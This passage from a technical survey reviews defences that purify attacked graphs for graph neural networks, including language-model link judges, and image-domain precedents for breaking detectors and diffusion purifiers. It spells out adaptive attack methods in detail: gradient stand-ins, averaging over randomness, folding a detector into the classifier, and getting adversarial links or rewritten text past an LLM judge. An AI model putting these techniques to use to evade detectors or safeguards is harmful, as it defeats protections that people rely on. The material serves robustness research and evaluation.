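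The prompts change how strict the detector is with a whole group of nodes. Suppose two linked nodes have the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the prompt $(0.5,0.5)$ to both raises it to 0.6, which makes the detector more likely to keep the edge. Adding $(-0.5,-0.5)$ instead lowers it to −1. Since every node in a group receives the same vector, the prompts cannot target individual edges.

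The frozen detector deletes the low-scoring edges from the prompted graph, and a classifier trains on the rest. The classifier's loss also updates the prompts. The labels come from the training nodes and from an MLP's most confident predictions. The defender therefore needs to simulate attacks only on the source graph. Pubmed and Cora have different numbers of features per node, so their features must be converted to a common size before one detector can handle both, but the description omits this step.

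### Results under poisoning

The main test is the poisoning test that used GPR-GAE as a baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent under Metattack with a 50% budget, the larger of the two. GADC is a robust GNN built on a diffusion process. The last two columns show ProGAP with detectors pre-trained on Pubmed and on the product graph Photo.

| Graph | Attack | GCN | SVD-GCN | GADC | GPR-GAE | ProGAP, from Pubmed | ProGAP, from Photo |
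|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | none | 73.2 | 68.6 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 73.2 | 70.7 |
| Citeseer | 50% | 41.2 | 52.0 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 69.7 | 66.2 |
| Cora-ML | none | 83.9 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| Cora-ML | 50% | 38.9 | 46.4 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| Pubmed | none | 84.0 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 84.9 | – | 85.4 |
| Pubmed | 50% | 65.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 81.3 | – | 82.0 |

The dashes mark omitted results for detectors pre-trained on the clean version of the graph they were defending. Across four graphs and three attacks, the best version of ProGAP beat every baseline in 22 of 24 attacked settings. On Pubmed, ProGAP's lead is under one point, and SVD-GCN performs nearly as well. The detector pre-trained on Photo still worked on citation graphs, though the one pre-trained on Pubmed usually did better.

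The results for a third version, pre-trained on a graph of computer products, appear to contain copying errors. Its reported accuracy on Citeseer under Metattack at 50% is $73.97\pm1.12$, which is higher than on the clean graph and identical to its reported accuracy on Cora under a different attack.

The detector contributes more than the prompts. Under GraD at 25% on Cora, the full system reached 76.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 60.5% without the learned score, 65.7% without the cosine similarity, 69.9% without the prompt for low-similarity nodes, and 75.1% without the prompt for low-degree nodes. On Pubmed, removing either prompt lowered accuracy by less than one point.

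ProGAP was several times faster than GPR-GAE, but the time saved was small in absolute terms, and SVD-GCN was as fast as ProGAP on Cora. Reusing a pre-trained model would matter more to someone who has to protect many graphs or very large ones, but the largest graph ProGAP defended was Pubmed.

### The white-box attack on ProGAP

The paper also defines an attacker who knows the detector, the prompts and the classifier, and who looks for edge changes that get past the purifier and maximise the classifier's loss on the purified graph. The attack is a greedy gradient method that the paper credits to Mujkanovic and colleagues. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, under poisoning by this attack and by Metattack, which was not aimed at ProGAP.

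| Graph | GCN, Metattack 25% | GCN, white-box | ProGAP, Metattack 25% | ProGAP, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 57.5 | 45.6 | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| Cora-ML | 60.0 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| Pubmed | 70.5 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 84.6 |

ProGAP's accuracy was about three points lower under the white-box attack than under Metattack on Citeseer and Cora-ML, and five points lower on Cora (72.1% compared with 77.4%). It was still much more accurate than the GCN on these graphs. When the attack came after training instead, ProGAP's accuracy was one to two points lower, at 71.5% on Cora and 66.0% on Citeseer.

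The paper gives no budget for these attacks, and some seem to have been weak. On Pubmed the white-box attack lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy by only 1.4 points from its clean level, while Metattack lowered it by 13.4. ProGAP's 84.6% under the white-box attack is therefore not evidence of robustness. The GRAND baseline also looks broken, because it scored $27.80\pm0.02$ on Cora-ML both before and after training, which is what a model that puts every node in one class might score.

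It is also unclear whether the attacker optimised against ProGAP. The results section describes the attacks as "targeting classical defenses", which could mean that the attacker computed them against defences such as SVD-GCN and GNNGuard and then applied them to ProGAP. An attack through ProGAP itself would have to pass gradients through the detector's hard deletion step. Under poisoning, it would also have to account for how the altered graph changes the prompts. The paper describes no method for either. Until someone runs such an attack, the white-box figures are loose upper bounds on ProGAP's robust accuracy.

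### Language models as judges of single links

ProGAP compares nodes by their feature vectors, which for citation graphs are mostly word counts. A language model can instead use the text of the papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 6, how relevant two linked papers were to each other and to write a short analysis.

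Putting every pair of Pubmed papers to GPT-4 would have cost about $9.72 million, so they trained a smaller model to imitate it. They attacked a clean citation graph with Metattack, Nettack and MinMax and had GPT-4 rate the added links and a sample of genuine ones. They dropped the cases where GPT-4 had misjudged the link, such as an added link with a rating above 3. This left ratings for 26,518 links, with which they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The resulting system is called LLM4RGNN. It works on a new graph as follows:

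1. The fine-tuned model rates every link in the attacked graph, and the system deletes those rated 4 or lower.
2. A small network learns from these ratings to predict whether two papers belong together, using compact numerical summaries of their texts.
3. The small network proposes missing links, and the system adds the best few for each node.

The fine-tuning took under nine hours and happens only once. The model takes between half a second and a second per link, and cleaning all of OGB-arXiv took about seven hours.

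On a sample of OGB-arXiv, Metattack with a 20% budget reduced a GCN's accuracy to 34.0%. LLM4RGNN raised it to 69.2%, slightly above its 68.2% on the clean graph. At the same budget, accuracy with LLM4RGNN was 81.4% on Cora, 74.1% on Citeseer and 85.0% on Pubmed, at most three points below the clean results.

The third step changes the graph a great deal. On Pubmed under the 20% attack, the system deleted 4,972 adversarial links and added 97,057 new ones, more than twice as many as the clean graph contains. The classifier then worked mostly with a graph the language model had built from the texts, which helps explain why the size of the attack made so little difference.

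### Filtering links by the similarity of their embeddings

Running a language model once per node takes less compute than running it once per link. The model turns each node's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Ma and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each link's endpoints and delete the link if the similarity is below a threshold. They then train a GCN on the remaining graph, using the embeddings as node features.

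They tested the filter with embeddings from E5-Large, a language model with about 300 million parameters, and from TAPE, which has GPT-3.5 write an explanation of each paper and passes the text to a smaller model. Metattack and PGA, which concentrates on vulnerable nodes, changed 20% of the edges, and DICE changed 40%. Tape-arxiv23 is a sample of computer science papers from 2023 or later, which many language models are unlikely to have seen in training. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent.

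| Graph | Attack | TAPE, attacked | TAPE, filtered | E5-Large, attacked | E5-Large, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | none | 93.1 | – | 93.1 | – |
| Pubmed | Metattack | 84.9 | 94.2 | 84.7 | 94.0 |
| Pubmed | DICE | 85.7 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 93.9 |
| Pubmed | PGA | 92.8 | 94.2 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | none | 74.5 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Tape-arxiv23 | Metattack | 71.3 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 73.1 |
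| Tape-arxiv23 | DICE | 67.1 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 72.1 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | PGA | 72.9 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

On Pubmed, every filtered result beats training on the clean graph by about one point. The purifier's results table shows a gain of about seven points for E5-Large, but this is probably due to a copying error. The table lists the clean accuracy as 87.15%, which elsewhere in the paper is the figure for a different embedding and a different GNN, while the clean accuracy for E5-Large is 93.06%. On Tape-arxiv23, the filter with TAPE beats the clean graph by up to 0.4 points.

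Accuracy can be higher on a purified graph than on the clean graph because some genuine citations join papers from different classes, and the filter deletes many of these along with the attacker's links. A fairer comparison would also run the filter on the clean graph, but the table doesn't include that result. TAPE's three filtered results on Pubmed differ by only 0.03 points, although the attacks are very different. The filter may be leaving much the same links each time, all between papers with similar texts.

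Much of the robustness comes from the embeddings, not the filter. Under Metattack on Tape-arxiv23, a GCN with word-based features reached 51.0% accuracy. TAPE's embeddings raised this to 71.3% with every adversarial link still in place, and the filter added 3.6 points. The filter did little on Cora. Under DICE with TAPE embeddings, it raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.7%, ten points below the clean result.

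The threshold has to suit the graph, and Ma and colleagues found that graphs with higher homophily usually need a lower one. A defender who has only the poisoned graph would have to choose the threshold without knowing the original homophily. Although the filter reuses a pre-trained model, its embeddings still need some training on the new graph. The two embeddings in the table did best partly because their language models had been adjusted to each dataset.

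### What it costs an attacker to get past the text

A threshold on better embeddings is still a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows it can search only among node pairs that pass, as with the Jaccard filter. None of the attacks on Ma and colleagues' filter did this. How much harder the better embeddings make the attack depends on how many pairs of nodes have similar texts but different classes, and on how much damage a link between such a pair does.

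Ma and colleagues roughly measured how common such pairs are. For each Pubmed paper, they found the papers with the nearest embeddings and checked whether the labels matched. With word-based features, 24% of the nearest papers belonged to another class. The figure was 18% for an off-the-shelf OpenAI embedding model and 7% for E5-Large after fine-tuning. If the 7% figure holds for each paper's ten nearest neighbours, an attacker could choose from at least 6,500 different pairs. That is close to the 8,900 changes that a 20% budget allows, and it excludes the less similar pairs that a usable threshold would also have to accept.

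The filter probably reduces the damage each adversarial link can do more than it reduces the number of links available to the attacker. Ma and colleagues report that linked papers on clean Pubmed have an average cosine similarity of 0.93 under E5-Large, and that Metattack lowers the average to 0.88. If the attack only added links, they had an average similarity of about 0.66. For vectors of length 1, a neighbour with similarity $s$ lies at a distance of $\sqrt{2-2s}$, which is 0.82 at $s=0.66$ and 0.37 at $s=0.93$. An added neighbour as similar as a typical genuine one therefore shifts the GCN's average less than half as far as one at 0.66. This limit holds only if the classifier uses the same embeddings as the filter. If it uses word counts, a link can pass the filter even though the two papers have very different features.

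The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the earlier work on LLM4RGNN. Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker who has access to the fine-tuned judge and adds only links that it rates 4 or higher. On Pubmed with a 10% budget, these links lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 81.5%, whereas ordinary Metattack lowered it to 67.5%. Avoiding the judge thus reduced the damage by about three-quarters. With LLM4RGNN in place, accuracy under the restricted attack was 84.8%.

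Evading LLM4RGNN could be easier than this test suggests, because the attacker probably did not search very hard. Rating all 194 million pairs of Pubmed papers at 0.64 seconds each would take nearly four years on one machine, so the attacker cannot have chosen from the full list. A better attacker could shortlist pairs using embeddings that are quick to compute, then follow the GCN's gradients within that shortlist. However, the test lets the attacker use links rated exactly 4, which LLM4RGNN's stated rule would delete.

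How hard it is to get adversarial links past the judge also depends on the subject matter. Metattack is not designed to avoid the judge, but at the 10% budget 39% of its links on Pubmed got past it, compared with 11% on Cora and 4% on the OGB-arXiv sample. All of Pubmed's papers are about diabetes, so papers in different classes can easily look relevant to each other.

An attacker who can write text does not need to find a similar node. *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is an attack in which language models rewrite the target's text and choose up to two link changes to match it. Another language model then rated how plausible each link was, based on the texts of the two nodes it joined. On Cora, it gave a high rating to 67% of the genuine links, 45% of S-GAP's, 5% of Nettack's and 0.1% of Metattack's. When the researchers reversed the link changes with the lowest ratings, S-GAP kept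 at least 85% of its success rate.

S-GAP attacked language models that read graphs, not GNNs protected by a purifier, and part of its success came from rewritten text, which an edge filter leaves in place. On Cora it changed 45% to 51% of the models' correct predictions, while rewriting the text alone changed 15% to 42%. A stricter filter that kept only highly rated links would delete more than half of S-GAP's links, but also a third of the genuine ones. When the attack could only add one new node with at most two links, it changed just 3% to 7% of predictions on Cora, although 69% of its links looked highly plausible.

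*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) also argues that defences that prune edges by similarity fail when the attacker alters the text as well. It proposes GALGUARD, in which a language model corrects the text before a filter removes edges.

Relying on text also changes which attacks work best. In *ZeroGAR*, a benchmark of models that classify graphs they have never seen, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GNN-based models lost 18% of their accuracy when links were attacked and 8% when text was attacked. Models that turn the graph into text for a language model lost 3% under link attacks and 21% under text attacks. Existing graph defences did not consistently help on the unseen graphs, and some lowered accuracy even without an attack.

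## A precedent from images: detectors and diffusion purifiers under direct attack

DiffSP appears not to have been tested against an attacker who knew about it, and the direct attacks on GOOD-AT, GPR-GAE and RGDM came from the defences' own designers. Image classification has a longer record, in which researchers have spent years trying to break detectors and purifiers built by others.

An image attack usually changes every pixel a little. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, the usual limit is an $\ell_\infty$ distance of $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each colour value can then change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

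### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its method but had to train a copy on other data. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

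Their method for attacking a classifier and a detector together is short. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$ of $N$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be positive when the detector flags the image $x$. They define a single network with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \ \text{ for } i\le N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j .$$

If the best ordinary class scores 8, the extra class scores 12 and wins when the detector gives 0.5, but scores 6 and loses when the detector gives −0.25. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ output a particular wrong class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. One detector caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. The attack on $G$ evaded it every time, with changes only about a tenth larger than those of the attacks that ignored it.

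Hiding the detector's weights helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained a similar detector on half of the data and attacked it. The resulting images fooled the original detector 98% of the time.

Two of the failures resemble cases on graphs. One detector relied on the finding that attacks alter an image's weakest principal components, much as SVD-GCN relies on attacks altering small singular values. The pattern came from the digit images, whose border pixels are almost always black, and it was absent on CIFAR-10. Another detector flagged images whose internal representation was unlike that of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated the altered image more typical than the original 80% of the time. Methods that treat adversarial inputs as out-of-distribution, such as GOOD-AT, may fail in the same way.

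The hardest detector to beat ran the classifier many times with randomly chosen units switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. The first attack on it used the same trick as above, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then replaced the loss with one that pushed many random versions of the network towards the same wrong class, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. The changes needed on CIFAR-10 were five times larger, though still invisible. If they had stopped after the first loss, the detector would have looked fairly robust. The attack on GOOD-AT may have a similar fault in its mismatched penalty.

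### A stand-in for missing gradients, and an average over randomness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sorts the causes of missing or misleading gradients into steps with no useful derivative, random steps, and long chains of computation that make the gradient vanish or explode. Each has a counterpart among graph defences: GOOD-AT's hard deletions, DiffSP's random draws and GPR-GAE's repeated passes.

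The remedy for a step without a useful derivative is a differentiable stand-in. Suppose a purifier $g$ feeds a classifier $f$. The attacker runs the real $g$ to compute the output, but when working backwards to get the gradient, uses the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly. If $g$ changes its input only slightly, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

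This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Keeping the real $g$ in the forward pass matters, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the stand-in in both directions was sometimes completely ineffective.

For a random defence, the attacker averages. If $t$ is the defence's random transformation, the attacker wants an input that does badly on average over $t$, and

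$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_k(x)).$$

This is expectation over transformation (EOT). With $n=20$ samples, the random error in the gradient is about 4.5 times smaller than with one.

These two techniques broke several defences whose designers had thought a direct attack impractical. PixelDefend, a purifier that uses a generative model to find the most probable image near its input, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. An attack using a stand-in reduced this to 9%. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers described an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging over samples of those choices reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The techniques still work on simple defences. In *Agentic-Level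 Adversarial Purification* (2026), which concerns AI agents that read web pages as images, an attacker who knew the defence reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was random noise.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list symptoms of hidden gradients, including a direct attack that does less damage than a transfer attack, and an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on its changes. ProGAP has the first symptom on Pubmed, where the white-box attack did less damage than Metattack, though the white-box attack's unknown budget may be the reason.

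### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which does for images what DiffSP does for graphs. It adds random noise to the incoming image,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\;x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon ,$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls as the diffusion time $t^*$ grows. A pre-trained diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. More noise also erases more of the picture, so $t^*$ has to be a compromise. They used a tenth of the full schedule on CIFAR-10. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion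 models, the attacker's change is at most 0.063, about a fifth of that.

To test DiffPure against an informed attacker, Nie and colleagues needed gradients through the whole denoising process, which would take too much memory to compute in the ordinary way. They used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation alongside the first to get the gradient and needs only constant memory. With 20 noise samples per attack step and 512 test images, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 70.6% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best comparable model with adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, DiffPure's accuracy was 40.9% at a limit of 4/255, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training.

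### The re-tests

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method gave poor gradients, because its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they built a shortened version of the purifier and computed gradients directly through it. They attacked DiffPure using PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise samples per step. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with direct gradients. AutoAttack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.6% even with direct gradients.

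Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), whose paper *ADBM* proposes a rival purifier, did not use the shortcut. They recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, which let them differentiate through the full process. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent, for two sizes of classifier.

| Test | Gradients | Noise samples per step | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
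|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Adjoint method | 20 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Re-test, 2023 | Through a shortened purifier | 20 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| Re-test, 2024 | Through the full purifier | 20 | – | 45.8 |
| Re-test, 2024 | Through the full purifier | 40 | – | 45.6 |

Lee and Kim measured 66.0% for an adversarially trained model of the smaller size, so DiffPure went from five points ahead of adversarial training to well behind it. On ImageNet, DiffPure dropped only about two points, to 38.7% at 4/255 with 20 samples, but Lee and Kim could run only 20 attack steps.

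Attacking through a stand-in for the purifier works much less well on diffusion purifiers than on simpler ones. An attack that treated DiffPure as the identity function left its accuracy at 81.4%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, whereas a diffusion purifier changes even clean images substantially. A learned stand-in can fail too. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack at 8/255 through a network that imitated Lee and Kim's purifier left accuracy at 69%, while direct gradients cut it to 42.2% at half that perturbation.

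One of Lee and Kim's side experiments bears directly on DiffSP. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, pulls each denoising step towards the input image to preserve its meaning, as DiffSP's guidance pulls the graph towards the attacked one. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with guidance based on either squared error or SSIM, a similarity measure that compares local patterns.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Stand-in attack | Direct gradients |
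|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Squared error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| SSIM | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Guidance appeared not to reduce accuracy under the weak attack, but it reduced accuracy by up to 31 points under the strong one, presumably because it also preserves the attacker's changes, as DiffSP's guidance can.

### Where the image purifiers stood in 2025 and 2026

The figure had not settled near 46%, even though Li, Sun and colleagues had found that adding samples or steps did no further damage. In *DiffBreak*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all the earlier gradient code. In some versions, rounding made the backward computation visit slightly different time steps from the forward one, and no version propagated the gradient through the guidance. They fixed these errors and used up to 128 noise samples per step on CIFAR-10.

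Kassis and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. Earlier tests mostly purified each final image once. But a random purifier gives a different result each time, and an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly needs only one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had raised the same objection in *DiffHammer*. If each purification has a 20% chance of ending in a wrong answer, a single test usually counts the image as safe, but at least one of ten submissions succeeds 89% of the time. Under the stricter criterion, Kassis and colleagues brought the accuracy of diffusion purifiers below 17.2%. Part of the fall from 46% therefore comes from the criterion and part from better gradients.

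The defender can purify the input several times and take a majority vote. With the same 20% error rate, a vote among eleven independent purifications is wrong about 1% of the time. Kassis and colleagues found that voting restored some robustness against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. However, an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels still reduced accuracy to around zero. That attack is guided by how visible its changes are, so its result isn't comparable with the figures at 8/255.

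Randomness seems to provide much of the remaining protection. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic in their original tests, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knew their random choices, and concluded that the purifiers mainly avoid the attack's direction and do little to remove the perturbation.

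Designers of new purifiers now test them harder. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) was tested with 200 attack steps and 20 samples per step at 8/255, using exact gradients, because AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) add in *TARO* that some newer purifiers improve the image by running their own optimisation, and that these look far too robust when an attack ignores part of the gradient through that optimisation. Proper tests take a lot of computation. At 200 steps and 20 samples, attacking one image requires 4,000 purifications, or 400,000 runs of the diffusion network if each purification takes 100 steps. The successful attack in *Keep It Real* took two days on two high-end graphics processors for 64 images, even though the purifier had only nine steps.

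### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, given unlimited computation, a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations half that size.

His detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on an input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either refuses or gives the right class. From any such detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier with at least the same accuracy against attacks at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given an input $\hat x$, it works as follows:

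1. Run the detector. If it gives a class, output that class.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the class it gives there. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever accepted input $x'$ it finds, the triangle inequality gives

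$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon ,$$

so the detector's guarantee covers $x'$ and the class is right. Error-correcting codes work in the same way, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The result is useful for checking claims about detectors, although for images the search in step 2 is far too slow to give a usable classifier. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data, not computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. Nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust, even with unlimited computing time at prediction. So if a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far more robust than the best known one, either the detector is an unnoticed breakthrough or, more probably, it has not been tested against a strong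 enough attack.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with a Euclidean norm of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

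### Does the reduction hold for edge budgets?

The proof requires only that the attacker's limit be measured by a distance. The number of node pairs on which two graphs differ is a distance, because it is the same in both directions and going from one graph to another through a third never takes fewer flips than going directly. So if a detector is robust to $\Delta$ edge flips, there exists a classifier that is robust to $\Delta/2$ flips, rounded down.

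The rounding matters for small budgets. With $\Delta=1$ the implied classifier is robust to zero flips, so the reduction gives no reason to doubt strong claims about single-edge attacks. Tramèr's converse, which turns a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\epsilon$, also carries over when $\Delta$ is even. Applying half of the attacker's flips gives the graph it needs, which is halfway between the clean and the attacked one.

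Some common limits on graph attacks break the assumption. LRBCD normally caps the changes at each node at half its degree in the clean graph. A node with four links may gain two, but a node with six links may then change three, so the limit depends on the starting graph. Caps fixed in advance, such as two changes per node, cause no problem. Limits that allow only adding links or injecting nodes also break the assumption, because the search in step 2 can reach graphs that lack some genuine links, and a detector robust only to additions has no guarantee on those graphs.

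The search is also more feasible on graphs. If $\Delta=2$, the classifier has to try only single flips. On Cora that means at most 3.7 million graphs, which is slow but possible. At $\Delta=4$ there are about $7\times10^{12}$, and the number soon becomes unmanageable as $\Delta$ grows. For very small budgets, then, a strong detector might in practice provide a strong classifier, which makes Tramèr's argument for suspicion somewhat weaker.

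Few graph detectors report what the check requires, which is a false-alarm rate and a miss rate at one threshold. EDoG reports only an AUC, and Tramèr left out detectors that did so. GOOD-AT deletes edges and always gives a prediction, so it is already a classifier. Zhang, Khan and Coates' test for attacked nodes does fit, if the defender withholds predictions for flagged nodes. On Cora, the GCN's errors on clean targets (13%), the false alarms (up to 15%) and the missed attacks (20.5%) add up to 48.5%. Subtracting this from 100% leaves 51.5%, which by the reduction is the accuracy of some classifier at half Nettack's budget. Judging whether that is plausible requires a trusted best result for robust classification at the same budget. Adversarial training provides one on CIFAR-10, but graph learning has nothing as well tested, since in the 2022 re-test most defences did no better than a tuned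 GCN.

### What else carries over to graphs

The two attack techniques apply directly, but the identity function is a poor substitute for an edge filter. JPEG compression weakens every change slightly, while a filter deletes some adversarial edges and leaves others intact. An attacker who treats the filter as the identity function keeps choosing edges that it will delete. A useful substitute has to predict which edges survive, as the weights $W$ did in the attack on SVD-GCN.

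Discrete inputs do not by themselves protect a model. One of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke converted each pixel into a row of zeros and ones. Its designers' own attack, built for this discrete input, left accuracy at 50% for perturbations of about 8/255. An attack that replaced the conversion with a smooth approximation reduced accuracy to zero. On graphs, an attack that optimises continuous values must still round them to whole edges, which can waste part of its budget. Searches that don't use gradients, such as EvA, avoid this problem. Diffusion purifiers for text, which is also discrete, have been tested as lightly as those for graphs. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that no published adaptive attack has yet broken either of the two main text purifiers.

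The case for diffusion purification is weaker on graphs than on images. DiffPure can add noise several times larger than the attacker's change to any pixel and still leave a recognisable picture. On a graph, an edge budget allows few changes, but each one adds or removes a whole edge, and noise strong enough to hide a fake edge also hides genuine ones. The purifier therefore has to rely on what it has learned about which edges are plausible, which an attacker can study.

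The computation required is a poor reason for leaving out direct attacks on small graphs. DiffSP predicts a state for each of Cora's 3.7 million pairs at each of about six steps, or 22 million values per purification. DiffPure predicts 3,072 colour values at each of 100 steps, or about 307,000 per image. But a single attack on a graph covers all the test nodes, while the image tests needed 512 separate attacks. By this crude count, attacking DiffSP on Cora with 200 attack steps and 20 samples would take about a seventh of the work that Li, Sun and colleagues did on DiffPure. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of nodes, which rules out both the attack and the defence on OGB-arXiv.

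Repeated submission may matter more on graphs than on images because a fake link stays in the graph once added. If the defender purifies the graph before each round of predictions, the attacker gets a new random draw every time without doing anything more. A majority vote would help, but it requires several purifications per round.

A graph purifier can also make a prediction depend on nodes that the classifier alone would ignore. An image purifier cleans each picture separately, and a two-layer GCN ignores anything more than two links from the target. But GPR-GAE's filters reach seven links and run up to five times, and DiffSP's guidance compares every pair of nodes. A change far from the target can therefore alter the scores of the target's own links, and an attacker might use this to make the purifier remove genuine ones. Such an attack would leave the target's neighbourhood unchanged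 until the purifier removed those links. No test of these purifiers looked specifically for this kind of attack, although the direct attacks on GPR-GAE could in principle have found it.
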